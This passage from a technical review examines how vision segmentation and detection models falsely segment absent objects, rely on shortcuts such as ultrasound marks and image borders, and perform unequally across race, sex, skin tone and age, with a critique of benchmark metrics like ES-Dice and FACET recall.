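Larger models were only slightly better at not segmenting absent objects. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised all the IoU differences for LISA and PixelLM, but most CMS values barely changed, and LISA's CMS got worse for text swaps on reasoning prompts.

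The paper concludes that models that reason before segmenting are more prone to false masks, perhaps because each step of reasoning amplifies what the text suggests. VisionReasoner's results support this, since it had the worst CMS in three of the four conditions. Seg-Zero's results do so only on reasoning prompts. On referring prompts after an image edit, only SESAME and RobustSeg had a lower CMS than Seg-Zero, and no model had a higher IoU difference. The reasoning models also differ from the others in their training and underlying networks, so running one of them with its written reasoning switched off would be a fairer test.

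### Whether image edits fool models more than text swaps

HalluSegBench's main finding is that models draw more false masks when the object is edited out of the image than when the prompt names something else. The paper interprets this as a sign that models rely on the scene instead of on visual evidence for the object. CMS supports the first claim. Across nine models and two kinds of prompt, it is higher after the image edit in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception is VisionReasoner on referring prompts.

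The IoU differences agree in only 12 of the 18. On referring prompts, PixelLM-7B, Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner did better after image edits than after text swaps. The gap is tiny for PixelLM-7B (0.407 against 0.395) but larger for Seg-Zero (0.53 against 0.44). Averaged over all models and test pairs, CMS rises from 0.40 for text swaps to 0.62 for image edits, while the IoU difference barely falls, from 0.42 to 0.40.

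Both IoU differences start from the same overlap with the original object, so when the image difference is higher, the false mask in the edited copy must fit the visible object less closely. If CMS is still higher for that copy, more of the false mask probably spills outside the object. Errors in the labels could contribute. Suppose Grounded SAM outlines only 800 of the taxi's 1,000 pixels, and a model asked for the bus outlines the whole taxi. The label error lowers IoU from 1 to 0.8 and raises CMS from 1 to 1.08. Imprecise labels would make image edits look worse on one score and better on the other, but errors this small can't explain most of the rise in CMS.

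A more serious doubt is that image edits could cause more errors simply because the edited pictures are more ambiguous. The generator has to fit each new object to the outline of the one it replaces. A giraffe drawn in the outline of an elephant may therefore look a little like an elephant, whereas the elephant in the original photograph looks nothing like a giraffe. Researchers could test this by asking people whether they still see an elephant in the edited picture, much as Gairola and colleagues asked people to name the objects in their generated scenes.

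Even with perfect edits, a model may falsely mask the giraffe as an elephant either because it associates savannah with elephants or because the giraffe is the closest match to the prompt. HalluSegBench always leaves a similar object in the image, so it can't distinguish these causes.

### Training on the same kind of edit

Li and colleagues trained RobustSeg on all four combinations. For the two mismatched ones, the target was an empty mask and a written "no such object" answer. The pairs came from the benchmark's training split and made up about 6% of the training mix. This gives RobustSeg an advantage over the other models, because it was trained on edits from the benchmark's generator.

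The paper reports 30% fewer hallucinations, which matches the average of four reductions in CMS relative to SESAME. CMS fell by 46% and 49% for text swaps but by only 6% and 18% for image edits, and the benchmark was designed to expose hallucinations after image edits. On reasoning prompts after an image edit, GLaMM did almost as well as RobustSeg (0.402 against 0.399) without this training.

The 6% figure is uncertain. In a breakdown by object size, RobustSeg does worse than SESAME on medium and large objects after image edits, and its lead on small objects is too slight to produce the overall gain. For text swaps, RobustSeg's CMS is more than 0.114 in every size group but only 0.106 overall. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the breakdown and the overall results can't both be right.

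RobustSeg also did better on FP-RefCOCO, which tests absent objects by changing only the text. It correctly judged whether the object was present 83.4% of the time, compared with 79.8% for SESAME and 51.4% for LISA-7B. RobustSeg's training data included examples from FP-RefCOCO as well.

### Painting the object out: CFCamo

A tester can also erase an object, leaving only background instead of a lookalike, and then ask the model to find it. Shetty and colleagues made the same kind of edit, but to see how it affected predictions for the other objects in the image. *CFCamo* (Li, Yoshie and Ieiri, 2026) asks for the erased object itself, using images of camouflaged animals. Standard tests for finding such animals contain one in every image, so a model never gets credit for reporting that there is none.

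The CF-COD benchmark pairs 2,352 test photographs with copies in which an inpainting tool has replaced the camouflaged animal with background. The prompt explicitly allows the model to answer that no camouflaged object is present. Pair Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model returns a box for the original but not for the copy, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. The table shows percentages for the largest part of the benchmark, which has 2,026 pairs.

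| Model | Returns a box on the original | Abstains on the copy | Pair Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-R1-7B, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning | 81.2 | 62.1 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, a general vision-language model | 73.9 | 88.7 | 64.6 |
| CFCamo, built on Qwen3-VL-4B | 94.0 | 94.2 | 88.2 |
| CFCamo without paired training | 99.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The last row shows how misleading a test without empty scenes can be. The standard test scores how well a model's mask matches the true one, from 0 to 1. The model in that row scored 0.879, slightly above the full model's 0.875, even though it reports an animal in almost every picture.

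Adding empty scenes to ordinary training did not solve the problem. Li, Yoshie and Ieiri trained on 1,000 examples and varied the ratio of images with animals to images without them from 3:1 to 1:3. On a smaller test set, the share of animals detected fell from 90.4% to 16.4%, while correct abstentions rose from 49.2% to 100%. Pair Accuracy never exceeded 59.2%. CFCamo reached 81.6% on that set by using reinforcement learning with a bonus for getting both images of a pair right.

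Pair Accuracy has two weaknesses. It counts any box on the original image as a detection, even if the box is in the wrong place. Also, every edited picture in CF-COD requires abstention, so traces of inpainting perfectly predict the correct answer. CFCamo could have learned to use these traces because the same tool made its training pictures. HalluSegBench avoids this problem by also asking for an object that is visible in each edited image. Testing CFCamo on unedited photographs of empty woodland or seabed would show whether it abstains without traces of inpainting.

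### How SAM 3 handles absent objects

SAM 3, which STRANGE-Bench used to label its pictures, multiplies the score of each candidate region by an estimate of whether the prompted object is in the image at all. Carion and colleagues test it on SA-Co/Gold, a benchmark of 168,900 pairs of an image and a phrase. In 84.4% of the pairs, the phrase names something absent. A model that always returned nothing would be right 84.4% of the time, so they measure decisions about presence with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

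MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP and FN are the numbers of phrases naming present objects that the model accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same counts for absent objects. The model accepts a phrase if it returns any mask with a confidence above 0.5. A perfect model has an MCC of 1, and guessing gives about 0. Suppose 156 of 1,000 phrases name a present object, and a model accepts 140 of those and 42 of the 844 that name an absent one. Its MCC is 0.80. With the same error rates but equal numbers of present and absent objects, its MCC would be 0.85, so MCC values from benchmarks with different proportions of present and absent objects aren't directly comparable.

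SAM 3 has an MCC of 0.82, compared with an estimated 0.94 for people, 0.57 for the best version of the detector OWLv2 and 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of SAM 3's ability seems to come from training on "hard negatives", plausible phrases for things that are absent from the image. In one set of shorter training runs, adding 30 hard negatives per image raised MCC from 0.44 to 0.68. In another set, the separate presence estimate raised it from 0.77 to 0.82. MCC does not measure the mask's position or fit, so the benchmark's main score multiplies MCC by a measure of mask quality on phrases that match something in the image.

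SA-Co/Gold doesn't isolate the influence of the scene. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests that influence more directly with a benchmark called CAFE. Its 2,146 edited images keep an object's outline but change the object's surface pattern, surroundings or material. Each image has a valid prompt and a misleading one. For example, the misleading prompt for a teddy bear in the snow is "polar bear".

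When only the surroundings changed, SAM 3 accepted 7.9% of the misleading prompts, compared with 70.5% for the detector YOLO-World and 98.1% for Grounded SAM 2. Testing the same prompts on the original photographs would show how many of these errors the new surroundings caused, since a model might mistake some teddy bears for polar bears whatever the surroundings. When the material changed, SAM 3 accepted 66.3%. Those prompts include "real airplane" for a cloud shaped like an aeroplane, so they test how the model interprets "real" as much as whether it can recognise the object.

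Liang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 check SAM 3's masks. This lowered the overall acceptance rate for misleading prompts from 21.2% to 13.5%, almost entirely because the rate fell for changed materials. But for changed surroundings, it rose from 7.9% to 12.0%.

SAM 3's caution also makes it reject prompts for things that are in the image. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) measured this on prompts for things other than ordinary object categories, such as shadows, edges and camouflaged objects. On photographs of camouflaged animals, SAM 3 accepted "camouflaged object" only 2% of the time but the animal's own name 67% of the time. Its presence estimate caused most of the rejections. With that estimate fixed at 1, the average IoU between the model's masks and the hidden animals rose from 0.010 to 0.469. Wording alone could also cause a rejection. SAM 3 accepted "glass"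 on 93% of images that contained glass, but "see-through object" on only 1%.

Across seven such tasks, SAM 3 responded to 35.9% of prompts for things that were present and declined 99.6% of prompts for things that were absent. With the presence estimate fixed at 1, it responded to 90.5% of the former and declined 22.4% of the latter. LISA-7B, one of the models in HalluSegBench, responded to every prompt for something present but declined only 8.1% of prompts for something absent. The 99.6% overstates how well SAM 3 recognizes absence, because two of the three sets of absent prompts used the phrases "camouflaged object" or "salient object", which SAM 3 nearly always declines even when the image contains such an object.

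## Medical scans: measuring marks, image borders and body fat

During a pregnancy scan, the sonographer freezes the image, types the body part's name on it and places small crosses, called callipers, at each end of the length to be measured. Hospitals store these marked images, and researchers train segmentation models on them. But in a live scan, the models have to outline organs before anyone has added marks. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model relied on the marks.

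Lin and colleagues argue that a segmentation model can also come to depend on text in a scan, though this isn't obvious. A classifier can use the word "femur" and ignore the bone, but a segmenter has to draw the bone's outline, which the word doesn't contain. In their view, this rules out only one kind of error, because a caption can't help a model outline an organ that isn't there. A model that has always seen the organ with its caption may still miss part of the organ when the caption is gone.

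### Callipers and text on ultrasound images

They trained a network on 80% of 3,775 third-trimester images, which show 13 structures in four views. They then ran it on each test image twice, once as stored and once with the text and callipers inpainted. The first two numeric columns give the average Dice score against a doctor's outlines, in percent.

| View | Dice, with marks | Dice, marks removed | Agreement before and after marking, original model | The same, model trained without marks |
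|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.0 | 70.9 | 89.1 | 98.4 |
| Abdomen | 82.1 | 78.9 | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| Femur | 93.8 | 91.8 | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| Cervix | 76.3 | 71.8 | 82.4 | 97.0 |

Removing the marks lowered Dice by 2 to 6 points in every view. Traces of inpainting could explain part of the drop, as with the cars that Shetty and colleagues erased from street scenes.

The last two columns come from a test without inpainting. In 110 screen recordings from one hospital, the sonographer froze the image and then added the text and callipers, so the first and last frames show identical anatomy. Lin and colleagues measured the Dice score between the model's outlines on the two frames. A model unaffected by the marks would score 100, but the original model scored between 82 and 95. The largest change was for the cervix, which only ten of the recordings show.

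Inpainting the marks in the training images and retraining the model raised agreement between the two frames to at least 95 in every view. Agreement measures only stability, though the paper describes the increase as better performance. A model that drew the same wrong outline on both frames would score 100, and the paper gives no accuracy for the retrained model.

The tests also don't separate the effects of text and calliper marks. Text identifies the view, while a calliper on the edge of the skull also marks part of the outline. Removing one kind of mark at a time would show which the model depends on.

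### Lesions in the middle of the picture

The second shortcut in the paper involves zero padding rather than a visible mark. In a convolutional network, each layer computes a new value for a pixel from a small window around it. At the edge of the image, part of that window is empty, and many networks fill it with zeros to keep the output the same size as the input. These zeros provide information about a pixel's location that the network would otherwise lack, because they give pixels near the border a distinctive pattern, which spreads inwards from layer to layer.

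People who photograph skin lesions usually put the lesion in the middle, so pixels near the border of the training images almost always show healthy skin. A network can learn a shortcut from this and label anything near the border as background, even when a lesion is there.

To test this, Lin and colleagues cut each photograph in ISIC2017, a standard skin lesion dataset, into quarters and kept one at random, which put many lesions at the edge. They trained one U-Net on the original photographs and another on the quarters. They divided the test images into bands at increasing distances from the centre and computed Dice in each band. The score of the U-Net trained on the original photographs fell towards the border, while the other's stayed roughly level.

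This is good evidence that centred training images cause the failure, but weaker evidence that zero padding does. The first network had also rarely seen a lesion cut off by the frame, which could make lesions at the edge harder to recognise. Training it on the same photographs with a different kind of padding would separate the two explanations.

Lin and colleagues suggest mirroring the image at its border instead of adding zeros, but they expect this to weaken the shortcut without removing it, since mirrored pixels also form a recognisable pattern. They prefer random cropping during training, which breaks the link between the border and the background. Cropping takes little computation, yet fewer than 15% of papers on skin lesion segmentation since 2014 used it, according to a count they cite. Several other medical benchmarks also have centred targets in both their training and test images,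 so the problem would not show up in their scores. Vision transformers don't use zero padding, but they receive the position of each image patch as an input and might learn the same shortcut from it.

### A shortcut that is more common in one group

Dependence on a cue and unequal performance across subgroups are separate faults, but the first can cause the second. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found an example in classifiers that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Earlier studies had found that such classifiers worked better for one sex than the other, even when the training data had equal numbers of men and women.

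The classifiers used chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, as a cue. Among patients without a collapsed lung in one dataset, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. The difference in accuracy between the sexes was statistically significant on an ordinary test set, but not on one where drains were equally common in men and women.

Balancing the training data by sex would not have fixed the problem caused by the drains. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) imitated this situation in four classification datasets by making the misleading cue more reliable for one subgroup than for the other. They found that the choice of groups strongly affected how well methods such as group DRO worked, and that some choices gave worse results than using no method. A performance gap between two groups is therefore not enough reason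 to use those groups for bias mitigation, and it helps to know what causes the gap.

### Cardiac MRI and the make-up of the training data

Researchers have looked hardest for such a cause in heart scan segmentation. *Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis* (Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2021) reported the first known racial gap in a segmentation model. The study used scans of 5,903 people from UK Biobank, a long-running health study of volunteers. The model was nnU-Net, a widely used network that adapts its settings to each dataset, and its task was to outline the blood in the two main chambers of the heart and the muscle of the left one. The experts who drew the reference outlines did not know anyone's race or sex.

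A follow-up paper, *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2022), repeated the test on 5,660 people without known heart disease. The table shows the results.

| Group | People in training and validation data | People in test data | Mean Dice, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,570 (81%) | 1,025 | 92.4 |
| Asian | 313 (7%) | 83 | 88.3 |
| Black | 190 (4%) | 47 | 86.0 |
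| Other | 144 (3%) | 34 | 86.0 |
| Mixed | 136 (3%) | 34 | 84.5 |
| Chinese | 87 (2%) | 27 | 83.8 |

Before rounding, the groups' scores fall in the same order as their numbers in the training data. The data were 52% male, and the scores for men and women were almost the same, at 91.4 and 91.3. Both results are consistent with imbalance causing the gap. The racial differences remained after the 2022 study adjusted for age, sex, body size, blood pressure, heart volumes, diabetes, smoking and the centre that drew the outlines.

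The 2021 study tested the effect of imbalance by using a training and validation set with 87 people from each group. All six scores were then between 79.3 and 81.0. The gap almost disappeared, but every group scored lower than before, including Black participants, whose score fell from 85.9 to 79.8. The balanced training set was also less than a tenth of the original size, and without an equally small set in the original proportions, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from balance.

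Another of their experiments, which avoids this problem, kept the full training set but drew equal numbers from each group for every training batch. Dice scores rose from 85.9 to 93.1 for Black participants and from 84.5 to 93.8 for participants of mixed race, but fell from 93.5 to 90.9 for White participants. The scans had not changed, so the low original scores for Black and mixed-race participants can't simply mean that their hearts are harder to outline.

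### Looking outside the heart

Imbalance can cause a gap only if the groups' scans differ in a way that affects the network. To find the difference, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, trained classifiers to predict race from different parts of each scan. They selected 218 Black and 218 White participants matched by age and sex, so guessing would be right half the time.

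| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.9% |
| Whole image with the heart blurred | 91.3% |
| Only the experts' outlines | 74.2% |
| Image cropped to the heart | 55.4% |

Most of the information about race therefore lay outside the heart. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the classifier supported this. The most influential region was the heart in only 6% of the test images, another part of the body (such as the fat under the skin) in 42%, and an imaging artefact in 50%.

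Because predicting race and outlining a heart are different tasks, the researchers then trained segmentation models on cropped images. The performance gap between Black and White participants narrowed but remained significant. They concluded that differences in body fat outside the heart are a likely cause of the gap, and that the rest could come from differences in the heart itself or from surroundings left in the crops.

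One of the researchers' own checks casts doubt on the role of fat. The Black participants had a higher average body mass index (BMI) than the White participants, 28.6 compared with 26.9. When the researchers matched the groups by BMI as well as age, the accuracy of predicting race reportedly fell to 55.4%, yet the segmentation gap remained. If that figure is right, matching removed nearly everything the classifier had used but not the gap. However, the figure is identical to the one for cropped hearts, so it may be a copying error. BMI also doesn't measure where a person's fat lies. Body fat is a plausible partial cause of the gap, but these experiments don't establish how much it contributes.

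A simple classifier could also predict race from the segmentation networks' internal features with about 95% accuracy, whether the training data were all Black, all White or mixed. Since this accuracy hardly changed with the mix, race information in the features can't by itself explain a gap that does depend on the mix.

A group's share of the training data does not fully explain its scores. Lee and colleagues' study of group DRO and oversampling describes earlier experiments in which models scored lower on White participants, who made up 75% of the training data, than on Black participants, who made up the other 25%.

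### Cropping as a remedy, and a hospital without the gap

That study also made the cropping remedy usable for new patients, who have no expert outline to crop around. One network finds the heart in the whole image, and a second outlines it in the crop. The training data were the same as in the tests of group DRO, with only 15 Black people among more than 4,000. The error ratio in the table is the worse group's error (1 minus its median Dice) divided by the better group's, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal errors.

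| Method | Median Dice, White | Median Dice, Black | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 0.896 | 0.846 | 0.050 | 1.49 |
| Whole images, Black participants oversampled | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| Two-stage cropping | 0.959 | 0.937 | 0.021 | 1.52 |
| Two-stage cropping, Black participants oversampled | 0.958 | 0.941 | 0.016 | 1.38 |

The two measures of fairness disagree about cropping. It more than halved the gap but slightly raised the error ratio, because errors fell by a larger proportion for White participants than for Black participants. Oversampling on whole images is the fairest method by both measures, yet both groups got better outlines from cropping. (Some caution is in order, because crops made with the experts' outlines, which should have been the best case, scored only 0.917 and 0.888. The researchers suggest that the two-stage method did better because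 its crops were larger.)

The gap was much smaller in patients with suspected high blood pressure at St Thomas' Hospital in London, where the model trained on whole images had median Dice scores of 0.886 for 30 White patients and 0.879 for 54 Black patients. The difference was not significant, which means little with so few patients, but the gap of 0.007 was also only a seventh of the gap in UK Biobank. Oversampling, the best remedy on whole UK Biobank images, widened the St Thomas' gap to 0.012. Two-stage cropping with oversampling raised the scores to 0.928 for White patients and 0.920 for Black patients. The reason for the smaller gap is unclear, because these patients were younger and heavier than the UK Biobank participants and the test covered only one of the two phases of the heartbeat.

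### Combining accuracy and fairness in one score

When one method has a smaller gap between groups and another draws better outlines for everyone, ranking them requires a rule for weighing the gap against overall quality. *FairSeg* proposed such a rule along with a dataset of eye images, Harvard-FairSeg. The patients are 76% White, 15% Black and 9% Asian, and the dataset also records attributes such as gender, ethnicity and preferred language. The task is to outline two parts of the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. One is the cup, a hollow in the middle of the disc, and the other is the rim around it. Doctors compare their sizes to check for glaucoma.

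The equity-scaled Dice score divides the overall Dice score by a penalty for differences between groups:

ES-Dice = Dice / (1 + Σ_g |Dice − Dice_g|)

Here Dice_g is the score for group *g*. Suppose one model scores 0.90 on a group with 80% of the patients and 0.80 on the rest. Its overall score is 0.88, the group scores differ from that by 0.02 and 0.08, and its ES-Dice is 0.88/(1 + 0.02 + 0.08) = 0.80. A second model that scores 0.86 on both groups has an ES-Dice of 0.86, so it ranks higher despite its lower average. Many people would accept this ranking because the worse-off group gains 6 points.

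The same formula can also give a better score to a model that is worse for everyone, as happens in *FairSeg*'s own results. The table compares how well group DRO and the paper's new training method outline the cup, with patients grouped by preferred language.

| | Group DRO | *FairSeg*'s method |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, English | 0.8684 | 0.8670 |
| Dice, Spanish | 0.9085 | 0.9034 |
| Dice, other languages | 0.8849 | 0.8794 |
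| Dice, all patients | 0.8702 | 0.8684 |
| Sum of differences | 0.0548 | 0.0474 |
| ES-Dice | 0.8250 | 0.8291 |

*FairSeg*'s method wins on ES-Dice although its Dice score is lower in all three language groups. It wins mainly because it does less well on Spanish speakers and speakers of other languages, who score above average with both methods. ES-Dice penalises a group's score for being above average as much as for being below it, and weights every group equally. Those two groups together make up about 2.5% of the dataset, or about 50 people in a test set of 2,000, so chance could easily decide the result. The penalty also tends to grow with the number of groups, which makes scores for race (three groups) and gender (two) hard to compare.

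Reporting each group's score next to the combined one avoids most of these problems and also exposes mistakes. In the paper's results by gender, one overall Dice score for the cup is 0.8702, which can't be an average over men and women because it is lower than the scores for both men (0.8718) and women (0.8756).

### A breast cancer contest that ranked fairness

Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *The MAMA-MIA Challenge*, describe a contest in which fairness counted for half of each team's score. Teams trained models on breast MRI scans of 1,506 patients in the United States. The organisers tested them on patients from Spain, Poland and Lithuania, with 516 in the final test set. The main task was to outline the tumour. The ranking used

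score = (1 − λ) × performance + λ × fairness, with λ = 0.5

Performance is the average of Dice and a measure of the largest distance between the predicted and true outlines. For fairness, the organisers grouped patients by age, menopausal status and breast density. For each characteristic, they took the difference between the best and worst subgroups on both measures and averaged the two differences. The fairness score is 1 minus the average over the three characteristics, and the final score is the average of performance and fairness. For example, a team with a performance of 0.80 and an average difference of 0.10 gets (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85, which is lower than the 0.86 for a team with 0.76 and 0.04.

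Fairness made little difference to the top of the tumour-outlining table. The first four teams would have been the same on performance alone, and a team that had trained explicitly for fairness moved up to fifth. (The paper says that λ = 1 means performance alone, but by its own formula that is λ = 0.)

Garrucho and colleagues found no systematic differences by age, menopausal status or breast density. This held for age even though patients over 70 made up only 2% of the training data, compared with 18% of the European patients. In the heart scans, groups with such a small share of the training data had the lowest scores. A small share therefore doesn't always produce a gap, perhaps because tumours in older patients look much like those in younger ones.

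A second task shows how the formula can go wrong when models are poor. Teams had to predict from the same scans whether chemotherapy would eliminate the tumour. Only one team did significantly better than random guessing, and it came thirteenth because its accuracy differed so much between subgroups. Random guessing is about equally bad for every subgroup, so it gets a high fairness score.

The fairness score also left out tumour type, on the grounds that it is a feature of the disease and closely linked to treatment response. Yet the quality of the outlines differed clearly by tumour type. Models did best on triple-negative tumours, with a mean Dice of 0.76 for the top five teams, and worst on luminal ones.

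### The effect of size and shape on Dice

Small tumours also had lower Dice scores than medium and large ones, and the two hospitals with more small tumours had lower averages. This is partly due to how Dice is calculated, because the same boundary error lowers the score more for a small tumour. If a model draws a spherical tumour 1 mm too large all round, Dice is 0.73 for a radius of 5 mm and 0.93 for a radius of 20 mm. If one group of patients tends to have smaller tumours or organs, its Dice score will be lower even when the model places the boundary equally well for everyone.

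Shape has a similar effect, which may explain part of the racial gap in Harvard-FairSeg. With one tested model, Black patients had the lowest Dice score for the rim (0.776, compared with 0.844 for White patients) but the highest for the cup (0.873, compared with 0.867). *FairSeg* notes that Black people tend to have a slightly larger cup relative to the disc, and a larger cup leaves a thinner rim.

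Suppose two patients each have a disc with a radius of 50 pixels, but the cup's radius is 25 pixels in the first and 35 in the second. If a model predicts both cups with a radius 2 pixels too large, Dice for the rim is 0.97 in the first patient and 0.94 in the second, while Dice for the cup is 0.92 and 0.94. The same error therefore gives the patient with the larger cup a lower rim score and a higher cup score, as in the real results. The real gap for the rim is larger than in this example, so shape probably doesn't explain all of it. Measuring the distance between the true and predicted boundaries in each group would show how much of the gap remains unexplained.

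### Equal Dice, unequal clinical error

Doctors use heart outlines mainly to calculate volumes, and a good Dice score doesn't guarantee an accurate volume. If a model misses 5 ml of a 100 ml chamber and includes 5 ml outside it, the volume is right and Dice is 0.95. If it misses 10 ml and adds nothing, Dice is almost the same, but the volume is 10% too small.

In the 2022 study by Puyol-Antón and colleagues, the model had nearly equal Dice scores for men and women but larger relative errors for women in every volume and function it measured. The average error in the volume left after a heartbeat was 10.2% for women and 7.3% for men in the right ventricle, and 7.9% and 6.2% in the left. The left ventricle's absolute errors were the same for both sexes, but women's hearts are smaller, so the same error in millilitres is a larger percentage of the volume.

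The model outlined the heart muscle less accurately for Black participants than for White participants (Dice scores of 85.8 and 89.8), but its average error in the muscle's mass was slightly smaller for Black participants (7.3% compared with 8.4%). An audit that reported only Dice would have missed the larger errors for women and wrongly suggested that the model's mass estimates were less accurate for Black participants.

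Even a small error in volume can change a diagnosis. Doctors classify heart failure by ejection fraction, the share of blood the left chamber pumps out with each beat, using cut-offs at about 40% and 50%. An error of 3 percentage points could put a patient with a true value of 51% in the wrong category, but would not change the category of a patient at 65%.

Puyol-Antón and colleagues trained another model that included patients with heart muscle disease and tested it on 150 such patients, 107 of them White. For the category of 50% and above, the model's measurements led to a wrong decision for 7.5% of White patients and 23.3% of the others. For the lowest category, the rates were 3.7% (4 of 107) and 23.3% (10 of 43), and five of those 10 errors were among the 11 patients of mixed race. The difference is large enough to justify a bigger study, but this one included too few patients to show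 how often each group would get the wrong diagnosis.

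## Detecting and segmenting people across skin tone, age and gender presentation

The heart-scan studies had records of each participant's race and sex, but photographs from the web come without them. Anyone testing whether a detector finds all kinds of people equally well must therefore first judge each person's group from the picture. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) labels 49,551 people in 31,702 photographs in this way. Meta released the dataset only for testing, and its terms forbid training a model on the labels.

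### How FACET labels people

Gustafson and colleagues searched the captions and tags of a large image collection for 52 kinds of person, such as nurses, farmers and backpackers. They didn't use a detector or classifier, because the test would have left out anyone the model missed. Annotators from six countries discarded about 80% of the candidate images, including any with more than five matching people. They then drew a box around each person who fitted a category and recorded 13 attributes, including hair type and lighting.

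The labels describe how a person looks to a stranger. For gender presentation, the choices are more stereotypically male, more stereotypically female, and outside the gender binary. The age groups are under 25, 25 to 65, and over 65. For skin tone, annotators use the Monk scale, which has ten shades from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Three annotators each pick at least two neighbouring shades, and the person counts towards every shade picked. For example, if the annotators pick 4–5, 5–6 and 6–7, the person belongs to four tone groups. Annotators can also answer that they cannot tell.

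### Why FACET reports recall

Recall is easy to split by group because every missed person either has a skin tone label or lacks one for a known reason. False alarms belong to no group, so precision and AP are hard to split in the same way. Gustafson and colleagues therefore report only recall, and they measure disparity by subtracting one group's recall from another's.

FACET could not measure precision well, even across all groups combined. In a photograph of a guitarist and an audience, annotators boxed the guitarist but not the listeners, so a correct box around a listener would count as a false alarm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) had the same problem when they tested pedestrian detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, because they labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed.

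One way around the problem is to assign each false alarm to the people in the same picture. Gustafson and colleagues considered this for images with one person but saw no sensible rule for images with several. Even with one person, the result would partly depend on the scenery, because a group that often appears in crowded markets would be assigned more false alarms regardless of what its members look like.

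Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, computed AP separately for lighter- and darker-skinned pedestrians. Any such calculation needs a rule for predicted boxes around people outside the group. A common rule is to ignore a box if its IoU with one of those people meets the matching threshold, but this can create a gap by itself. Suppose a photograph shows one darker-skinned person, whom the detector boxes tightly, and three lighter-skinned people, whom it boxes loosely with an IoU of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the three loose boxes are ignored, and precision for the darker-skinned group is 1. At 0.75, those boxes no longer match anyone, so they count as false alarms and precision falls to 0.25. This effect lowers precision more for the smaller group, because more of the people around its members are outside the group.

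A third approach is to control who is in the scene. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) uses simulated streets filled with selected types of pedestrian. If the scenes otherwise match, a difference in false alarms must come from the pedestrians. The paper also proposes comparing the detector's average confidence across groups, separately for false alarms and correct detections.

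A detector may find people in one group with such low confidence that it would miss them after applying a confidence threshold. Average confidence can reveal this problem, which FACET's recall hides because it includes boxes of any confidence.

### Gaps at loose and strict thresholds

The table shows recall figures from FACET, in percent, for five comparisons. Faster R-CNN, DETR and Mask R-CNN detect people in general, while Detic, an open-vocabulary detector, detects a named kind of person. These detectors are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show how much a gap depends on the IoU threshold.

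| Model and groups compared | Recall at IoU 0.5 | Gap | Recall at IoU 0.75 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, lightest / darkest skin tone | 98.4 / 96.5 | 1.9 | 85.0 / 80.4 | 4.6 |
| DETR, lightest / darkest skin tone | 99.0 / 98.2 | 0.8 | 93.3 / 90.1 | 3.2 |
| Mask R-CNN boxes, more male / more female presentation | 99.3 / 99.0 | 0.3 | 88.0 / 84.7 | 3.3 |
| Mask R-CNN masks, more male / more female presentation | 98.1 / 97.5 | 0.6 | 84.6 / 82.9 | 1.7 |
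| Detic, younger / older backpackers | 55.3 / 35.3 | 20.0 | 47.4 / 33.3 | 14.1 |

Faster R-CNN draws at least a rough box around nearly everyone, but 13.4% of people with the lightest skin tone and 16.1% of those with the darkest get only a rough box, with an IoU between 0.5 and 0.75. That 2.7-point difference makes up more than half of the 4.6-point gap between the two groups at an IoU threshold of 0.75, so most of the gap comes from how accurately the model places the box.

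The smaller gap at 0.5 may still matter more, because missing a person entirely is a much worse error for a car that has to avoid people than drawing a loose box around them. At that threshold, the detector misses 1.6% of people with the lightest skin tone and 3.5% of those with the darkest, more than twice the rate. At 0.75, the miss rate is only about a third higher for people with the darkest tone, at 19.6% compared with 15.0%.

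Detic's gap between younger and older backpackers has a different cause. Detic often failed to recognise an older person with a backpack as a backpacker, but it placed the box well when it did. The gap is larger at 0.5 than at 0.75, so allowing looser boxes doesn't narrow it. Of the backpackers Detic found at 0.5, 94% of the older ones also had a box that passed at 0.75, compared with 86% of the younger ones.

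This example shows how to tell the two kinds of error apart, but it is weak evidence of a general age bias. Gustafson and colleagues chose it because backpackers had one of the largest age gaps among the 52 classes. The percentages for older backpackers are consistent with 18 and 17 people out of 51. For trumpeters, the gap is reversed: recall at 0.5 is 45.5% for older people and 26.7% for younger people.

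Gaps at strict IoU thresholds can also come from the labels. During their training, many FACET annotators drew person boxes that included held objects, such as guitars, until reviewers corrected them. Wilson and colleagues note that person boxes in the driving dataset BDD100K often include umbrellas and suitcases, while COCO's generally don't. If one group carries more luggage, a detector trained on COCO and tested on BDD100K will seem to place boxes less accurately for that group. Differences in box size can also produce gaps, because the same shift in pixels lowers IoU more for a small box, just as it lowers Dice more for a small tumour.

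### Boxes compared with masks

Mask R-CNN produces both a box and a mask for each person, so Gustafson and colleagues could compare the two on the same people. The gap between people with more male and more female presentation was about twice as large for boxes as for masks at an IoU threshold of 0.75, but slightly larger for masks at 0.5.

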